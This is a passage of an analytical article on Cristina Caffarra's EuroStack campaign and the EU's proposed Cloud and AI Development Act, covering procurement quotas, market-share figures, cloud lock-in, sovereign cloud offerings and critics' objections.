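Her main economic claim is that demand has to come before supply. Suppose a European cloud company could add a good database service for €50 million. No customer has committed to buying it, so no investor will fund it. The next customer then chooses Amazon because the European company has no database, and the company has even less reason to build one. A public contract worth €15 million a year could persuade investors to fund the service.

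She relies for her wider diagnosis on a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which came out two weeks before the conference. She accepts his account of fragmented markets, scarce capital and a productivity gap with the United States driven by the technology sector. She is warier of how others used it. In the pitch, she and her co-authors complained that Draghi's emphasis on cloud infrastructure was feeding a race to build data centres, many of them American-owned, which governments then called sovereign because they were in Europe.

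Draghi also wanted merger control to give more weight to innovation and European telecoms companies to be able to combine. Caffarra, who spent years arguing that authorities approve too many mergers, now tells European technology suppliers to merge. Her two positions are compatible as long as the suppliers are small, but that argument would not justify a merger of two large telecoms companies.

Caffarra insists that the project predates Donald Trump's return to office, and the conference took place six weeks before he was elected. But the political shift of 2025 gave her a much larger audience. The March letter opens with the Munich Security Conference in February, where the rift with Washington became clear. By May, Germany's new coalition agreement mentioned EuroStack, and the Dutch parliament had passed motions to halt migration to American clouds.

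The shift also strengthened the economic case for buying European. A government that buys a worse European product is probably wasting money if its only aim is growth. But it may be sensible to pay extra if Washington might use Europe's dependence against it, much as governments pay for gas storage they hope never to need. Caffarra has not said how much extra would be reasonable.

### Buying, selling and funding

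"Buy European" would change EU procurement law so that public bodies must spend part of their technology budgets with European suppliers. The January pitch extended this requirement to private companies, but by March the initiative was asking only that they be given incentives. Caffarra expected opposition from governments that see the United States as their historic partner, and named the Nordic and Baltic countries, Eastern Europe and Italy.

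In July 2026 Caffarra noted that there was still no duty to buy European. The Commission has proposed a Public Procurement Act. In Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Vanja Carlsson describes the reform of procurement law as an attempt to prioritise European companies.

Some buyers have chosen alternatives to US suppliers without being required to. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft products with open-source ones, and Airbus chose the French cloud provider Scaleway. Caffarra is less enthusiastic about governments developing their own office software, as France has done with LaSuite, because she wants the state to be a customer rather than a competitor.

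"Sell European" is a job for suppliers. In *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*, an interview with the European computing research network HiPEAC, Caffarra conceded that Europe has "lots of bits and pieces" but nothing a customer could use in place of Amazon or Microsoft. If a car parts maker wanted storage, a database and office software under one contract, and three European companies each sold one of them, the foundation would take the manufacturer's requirements to all three and help them prepare a joint offer. She doubts the companies would cooperate without the prospect of a sale.

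People in the initiative mean different things by "Fund European." Fermigier wants a public fund that invests through venture capital funds, and an end to subsidies for non-European technology. Berjon and colleagues thought a review of existing EU programmes could free more than €100 billion by 2030, since much of the money was going to research consortia that produced nothing anyone could buy. Caffarra now emphasises private capital most. She complains that European venture funds get a third of their money from government bodies, compared with 4% in the United States.

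### What the billions measure

Three yearly figures circulate in the campaign, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| €70 billion | All public-sector demand for IT | Caffarra, mid-2025 |
| €80 billion | Public procurement money that goes to the United States | Caffarra, to HiPEAC |
| €264 billion | Gain to the US economy from European businesses' reliance on American cloud and software | Fermigier, to HiPEAC |

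Caffarra told HiPEAC that reserving 20 to 30% of the €80 billion for European suppliers would be a sizeable "shot in the arm". That comes to €16 to 24 billion a year. She gave no source for the €80 billion, and it conflicts with her earlier estimate, because governments cannot send €80 billion abroad out of a total of €70 billion. The two figures may be based on different definitions of IT. If the €70 billion figure is used instead, 20 to 30% is €14 to 21 billion, which is a similar amount.

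It is less clear how much of this would be new business. Suppose European companies already win 20% of a €70 billion market, or €14 billion. A rule that reserves 30% of the market for them would guarantee them €21 billion, a gain of €7 billion. Redirecting 30% of the €56 billion that now leaves Europe would bring in €16.8 billion. The campaign has used both versions, and a law would have to choose one.

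The €264 billion probably comes from a study published by Cigref, an association of large French IT users. The May letter cites that study for the claim that over 80% of large European companies' spending on cloud and software goes to American providers. The €264 billion is spending by businesses, so procurement law could redirect little of it. Reserved public demand of €16 to 24 billion is only 6 to 9% of that amount, which fits Caffarra's remark that the public sector is "not remotely enough".

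Her target is for European suppliers to raise their market share in several segments from 10–20% to 30–40%. If the market doubles in the meantime, going from 15% to 35% would require them to increase their sales almost fivefold.

Reserved demand could help them get there, but only if the contracts are large and long enough to repay an investment, which is hard if 27 countries each order something slightly different. Several European suppliers also have to compete for the contracts, or the winner has little reason to improve. The winners also have to spend the money on their own products. The pitch warned that European cloud companies might survive only as resellers of American services, and a badly drafted rule would reward them for doing that. The best test is whether private customers, who are free to buy elsewhere, start choosing the same products.

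### Objections and her replies

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, calls Buy European protectionist. Caffarra replies that every other region buys from itself, that most demand would stay open to everyone, and that American trade experts have confirmed that the US would not sue under World Trade Organization rules. This is a reasonable answer on the law, but Washington can retaliate without suing. If fear of the Trump administration already slows the Commission's digital cases, as she believes, a law that takes billions from American companies would be an even bigger provocation. Blankertz (2026) instead argues in *Gegen Abhängigkeiten braucht es mehr Solidarität statt Abgrenzung* that the EU's plans copy Trump's logic that might makes right and even deepen dependence. Caffarra says she does not want autarky, but that barely answers this objection.

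ECIPE also expects higher costs and worse technology. Caffarra answers that critics are attacking a plan to replace everything, which she has never proposed. Reserving only a portion limits the cost, but the cost could still be large. The May letter says there is "no question" that European suppliers can meet the public sector's needs. A few weeks later, Caffarra wrote that some parts of the European cloud were much less advanced than the American ones or did not exist. The January pitch handled this better by proposing to recognise any significant extra costs and find a way to recover them.

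She also questions her critics' motives, as does the foundation. When CERRE, another Brussels think tank, recommended using several cloud providers at once rather than preferring European ones, EuroStack's *Manage the Dependency, or Build the Autonomy?* pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had helped fund CERRE's paper. Readers should know about that funding, and also that many of EuroStack's signatories would sell to the governments it wants to bind, but neither fact settles who is right about cost.

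The obvious precedent is Gaia-X, which France and Germany launched in 2020 to create a European alternative in cloud services. It produced standards but no real competitor to the hyperscalers. Caffarra blames the Commission for letting the hyperscalers join. Bonfiglio, who ran Gaia-X, more usefully blames Europe for working on theory and standards instead of acting in the market. EuroStack could fail in the same way, because it also wants to connect many small suppliers through common standards. Unlike Gaia-X, though, it plans to begin with a customer's requirements, which directly answers Bonfiglio's criticism. Whether this works depends on how many contracts the foundation can bring about, and on who takes responsibility when a service assembled from three companies breaks down.

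Other critics fear that Europe would replace American giants with its own. Caffarra finds this almost funny, because European suppliers are so small that they will have no market power for years. She is right about the market as a whole, but if only two suppliers can do the work in a tender restricted to Europeans, they have power over the buyer however small they are globally. Companies can also capture a policy without dominating a market. According to the pitch itself, Europe lags partly because large companies protected declining businesses with state aid and protectionist policies. The economists Cecilia Rikap and Aline Blankertz, whose view Cliffipedia summarises, support using procurement but warn against large cheques for would-be national champions.

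Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate, doubts that Europe needs a large technology industry. He observes that productivity has grown faster in the western United States than elsewhere in the country, while ordinary people's living standards have not. Caffarra replies that digital technology feeds into every other industry and that sovereignty "has value per se". Her first point is about using technology, and a German factory can use American software, so to answer Krugman she would have to show that factories gain more when the software comes from nearby. Her second point restates the aim without giving a reason for it.

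Caffarra often calls Europe a "digital colony". Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026) object in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech* that this denies historical injustice and hides the fact that Europe got itself into this position. She too holds Europe responsible, saying that American companies filled a vacuum it had left.

The public-interest critics disagree with Caffarra about what EuroStack is for. Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025), a response to Bria's report, points out that venture capital seeks maximum profit while public investment supports technology for the common good, and asks whether one can replace the other. Rikap, in Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), compares the cloud to a supermarket where customers rent software and never get access to the code. Gates, in *Europe’s Digital Sovereignty Agenda Must Include Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026),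 complains that the EU has no coherent strategy for shared public systems, which India Stack is known for.

Carlsson goes furthest in her Jacobin article, where she sees a contradiction in a policy that seeks public control over information but relies on private suppliers to provide it. A hospital that cannot afford to leave its cloud provider depends on it, whether the provider is based in Seattle or Paris.

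Caffarra's reply in *Again* is mostly impatient. She thinks that only companies selling products at a profit can build an industry, and that Europe has no time for debates about governance. Nobody can govern a European cloud that does not exist, but the hospital can get better terms before it signs than after, so this point does not answer Carlsson. The foundation's answer is that suppliers should use open-source software and open standards and charge no punitive fees for moving data out, so that the hospital could take its systems elsewhere. Fermigier, rather than Caffarra, made that case in the HiPEAC interview.

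## Sovereign cloud services and the Cloud and AI Development Act

Caffarra says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for 80 to 90% of European cloud use. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) puts their market share at over 70% and that of EU providers at 15%. Most of the remainder belongs to other American companies, such as Oracle and IBM. Caffarra's figure is too high for the three companies alone, but about right for all foreign providers together.

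The Commission's numbers match those of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Synergy counts spending on rented computing power, development platforms and hosted private clouds, but not on finished software such as Microsoft's office programs. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *For Approval*, a notice to its members, gives a lower figure for EU providers, under 13%. The "over 80%" in the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* is a different measure that covers all the digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property the EU gets from abroad.

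EU providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The market has grown a lot since 2022, so they must have won roughly 15% of the new business too, which was enough to keep their share but not to recover what they had lost.

### How lock-in works

Caffarra thinks that newcomers cannot compete for cloud customers on equal terms. As a hypothetical example, a software company starts with €100,000 of free credits from Amazon and builds its product on a database that only Amazon offers. Three years later, it pays Amazon €20,000 a month. A European provider offers an equivalent service for €15,000 a month, which would save the company €60,000 a year. But rewriting the product to switch would cost €400,000, and Amazon may charge a fee for moving the data out. The savings would take almost seven years to cover the rewrite alone, so the company stays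 with Amazon.

The European provider is also at a disadvantage with new customers. It can't afford to hand out credits on Amazon's scale, and it has no office software to bundle with its cloud services. Microsoft can also charge customers more to run its software on a rival's cloud than on its own. The UK's CMA concluded in July 2025 that this practice, exit fees and technical barriers to switching all harmed competition. It recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under its newer powers over digital markets.

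From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching providers. That will help, but in the example nearly all of the cost is the rewriting, not the exit fee. The European Commission concedes that the Data Act does nothing to create a more competitive European offer.

The DMA has covered cloud services since it became law in 2022, but the Commission waited until 18 November 2025 to open its first market investigations into them. Two concern whether Amazon and Microsoft should become gatekeepers for their cloud services, and the third concerns whether the law's rules suit the cloud. By June 2026 the Commission had designated no cloud provider, which illustrates Caffarra's complaint about speed.

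### What a "sovereign" cloud protects against

Caffarra told Resvoll (2026), in *Kaller Europa for en digital koloni*, that Microsoft had been very strong in Norway for years and that most people there were happy with this without thinking about what it meant. She said it was no longer acceptable in the geopolitical situation of 2026.

The American companies have responded to such worries with sovereign clouds, which they sell as protected from foreign control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. A separate German company runs it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says the service can keep working if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon. Microsoft promises to keep European customers' data in Europe under the supervision of European staff. Microsoft and Google also license their technology to French companies. Bleu, which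 Orange and Capgemini own, runs Microsoft's software, and S3NS, which Thales controls, runs Google's.

Whether these offers deserve the name depends on which of three risks a customer worries about.

| Safeguard | Foreign access to data | Suspension of service | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Europe | Little help if an American company controls the data | Little help against an order to the company | None |
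| European subsidiary | Helps if the parent company has no technical access | Helps if local staff can run everything alone | None |
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | Strong for stored data, weaker for data in use | None | None |
| Contractual promises | The provider can promise to contest an order, but not to defy a court | Mainly compensation afterwards | Helps if the contract guarantees exit terms and usable formats |

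The first risk comes mainly from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data controlled by a company under US jurisdiction, wherever the data are stored. The company can contest the order in court. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee the company would never hand over French data in this way, but said it had never happened. Amazon says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States. There is little evidence so far that US authorities have used the law to obtain European public bodies' data.

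Encryption is the best protection. If a hospital encrypts its archive before uploading it and keeps the only key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. But a cloud provider usually has to decrypt data to search a database or run an AI model on it. Specialised chips can protect the data during processing, though the customer then has to trust the chips.

The second risk is the "kill switch". The best-known example involves the International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister in late 2024. President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. Microsoft blocked Khan's access to his official email that May, according to El País' *Los sustos y la geopolítica obligan a Europa a acelerar esfuerzos* (2026). The company denied that Washington had ordered a reprisal, but did not explain why he had lost access.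 Its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

The critics' account and Microsoft's can both be true. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to serve a sanctioned person, so Microsoft didn't need a direct order from Washington. The case is worrying because the threat of penalties may be enough to make a company comply. The usual safeguards wouldn't have helped much, because even if Khan's emails had been stored in a Dutch data centre and encrypted with his own key, he couldn't have opened them without an account.

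Still, cutting off one man's mailbox is a much smaller step than cutting off a whole country's cloud services. Cutting off a country would destroy the American companies' business in Europe, so they would fight such an order hard. A government has to decide whether that is enough reassurance for its tax office or its army.

Lock-in makes the other two risks worse, because a customer who could switch providers in a week would be much less exposed to either. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, but office software is easier to replace than a hospital's whole cloud system.

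### The four levels of CADA

The European Commission proposed CADA on 3 June 2026. Its *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four levels of assurance, which deal directly with the first two risks.

| Level | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Main conditions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Provider, equipment and data in the EU | By the provider itself |
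| 2 | Yes, if the provider shows that foreign owners and governments cannot reach the data, disrupt the service or impose sanctions through it | Staff and technical support also in the EU | Independent audit |
| 3 | No, except from countries that the Commission approves | Staff with EU citizenship | Independent audit |
| 4 | No | No foreign control over how the software develops | Independent audit |

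The levels ignore hardware, so even a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud should pass level 1 easily, and it can't reach level 3 while Amazon owns it, unless the Commission approves the United States. Whether it passes level 2 depends on how the auditor reads "prevent access". Under a strict reading, no American-owned provider can pass while it can decrypt its customers' data, because a US court can order it to decrypt that data. If the auditor accepts a separate subsidiary, internal barriers and a promise to contest orders, Amazon probably passes. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, though the auditor must be independent and a national authority reviews the result.

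The French arrangements could fare better. Level 3 allows software from a foreign company if the provider blocks remote interference, has the security-relevant parts audited and keeps a plan for replacing them. A company like Bleu might qualify with Microsoft's software, unless the auditor decides that its dependence on Microsoft amounts to control. Such a company would fail level 4, because Microsoft decides how the software develops. Level 3 may therefore reward the reselling of American technology that Caffarra's 2025 EuroStack pitch warned about.

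The Commission could also open level 3 to American owners by approving the United States. The rules appear to prevent this, because an approved country must have no means of forcing a provider to interrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions, and the Khan case suggests that the United States has such means. But the Commission could be under trade pressure from Washington when it decides.

### Who has to use them

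Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order" in sectors such as energy, health, defence and justice. Public bodies would have to buy level 2, 3 or 4 services for these activities, depending on the risk, and the Commission could overrule a state that chose too low a level. Level 1 would be enough for everything else. A public body that has to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so, which is little time for a ministry with hundreds of old applications.

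A public body can still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The last exception could become a large loophole, since almost any move away from Microsoft's cloud will be expensive for an authority that has spent ten years building on it.

Caffarra wanted 20 to 30% of public technology spending reserved for European suppliers. CADA contains no such quota, though levels 3 and 4 would have much the same effect for the services they cover. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1. If governments put half of the remaining activities at level 2, about 15% of the total would be closed to American-owned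 providers. Defence or health may account for a larger share of spending than of activities, but the result would probably still fall short of what Caffarra asked for.

Two other provisions come closer to Buy European, but both are weak. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, public bodies would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European industry, but this credit must remain "ancillary and not decisive". Member states would also aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI contracts to innovative small companies. The European Commission wants European providers to have a larger market share by 2035 but does not say how large, whereas Caffarra has a target of 30 to 40%.

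### Discriminatory, or too weak?

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, wants Parliament and the Council to abandon the proposal. It predicts "fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways", because each member state would carry out its own risk assessment. It also objects to Article 31, which lets the Commission require risk assessments and protective measures from private companies in critical sectors. A bank or an electricity company might then have to drop a supplier it trusts.

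Warso and Irion worry about the opposite, that the law will preserve the status quo. They point out that most activities would never undergo the risk assessment, and that level 2 leaves room for American sovereign clouds. They also fear that the levels would become upper limits, so a city that wanted a level 3 service for its schools might not be allowed to require one. Techzine makes a similar criticism in its headline, *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US*.

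These two objections cannot both be very serious, because American companies lose business mainly at levels 3 and 4, while the status quo survives mainly at levels 1 and 2. If governments put few activities at the upper levels, CCIA has little to fear and Warso and Irion are right. CCIA is correct that level 3 discriminates by ownership, but that is easy to justify for a defence ministry because foreign ownership is the source of the risk.

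The critics who want a stronger law disagree about who should enforce it. Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka, in *Exit Strategy*, a September 2026 paper for the Open Markets Institute Europe, share CCIA's worry about fragmentation but want the Commission to take over enforcement for the major providers. Warso and Irion would rather transfer power from the Commission to an independent board, because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure. Caffarra's view that the Commission already holds back on its digital cases for fear of the Trump administration supports their case for a board.

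CADA would also try to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, partly through zones with faster permits. Verdi and colleagues warn that the new capacity might benefit only the American hyperscalers, and want conditions attached to the zones. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes CADA but fears that a few large companies would crowd out smaller projects in the zones. From the free-market side, Markeviciute (2026) argues in *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* that the goal is unreachable without "intrusive market engineering", and that CADA amounts to that.

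### What it might cost

The cost depends mostly on how much has to move. Suppose a government spends €1 billion a year on cloud services, and European ones cost 20% more. Moving 15% of that spending would add €30 million a year, or 3% of the total, while moving all of it would add €200 million a year. Rewriting software is a further one-off cost, which can exceed several years of price differences, as it did for the software company above.

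Cost estimates that assume every public contract will leave the American providers are much too high, because level 1 stays open to them, while estimates that compare only prices are too low because they omit migration. Nobody can give a firm figure until governments have carried out their risk assessments and the Commission has shown how strictly it will read the exception for disproportionate cost. Estimates also tend to leave out the benefit of bargaining power, since a government that can credibly threaten to leave Microsoft may get a lower price even if it stays.

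The Commission's own analysis has not settled the question. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the evidence behind proposals, gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but the Commission went ahead with the proposal.

### Caffarra's influence and the state of the law

CADA resembles Caffarra's programme in some ways, but there is no good evidence that she caused it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) traces the idea to the Draghi report, which predates EuroStack. Parliament also applied pressure with a resolution on technological sovereignty on 22 January 2026, and the European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026). Trump made it easier for the Commission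 to propose legislation, and EuroStack's letters and signatories may well have helped too.

The Commission now accepts part of Caffarra's diagnosis. It admits in the proposal that years of data-protection enforcement against reliance on foreign providers produced "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". She made almost the same point to Resvoll in November 2026, when she repeated that regulation alone does not build an industry.

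In July 2026, a month after the Commission published CADA, Caffarra was still complaining that Europe had no duty to buy European. She is right about the proposal as it stands, since a public body could meet level 1, and perhaps level 2, while still using Amazon.

Parliament and the Council have equal power over the final text, and in November 2026 both were still working on it. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technology and to help its own industry compete. The EESC's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supports the aim but calls for the money to be "secured rather than assumed". The most important change for the European suppliers Caffarra champions would be to move more public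 activities up to level 3 and make it harder to qualify there with licensed American software. This would cost the EU budget little and give those suppliers the guaranteed customers she has been asking for.
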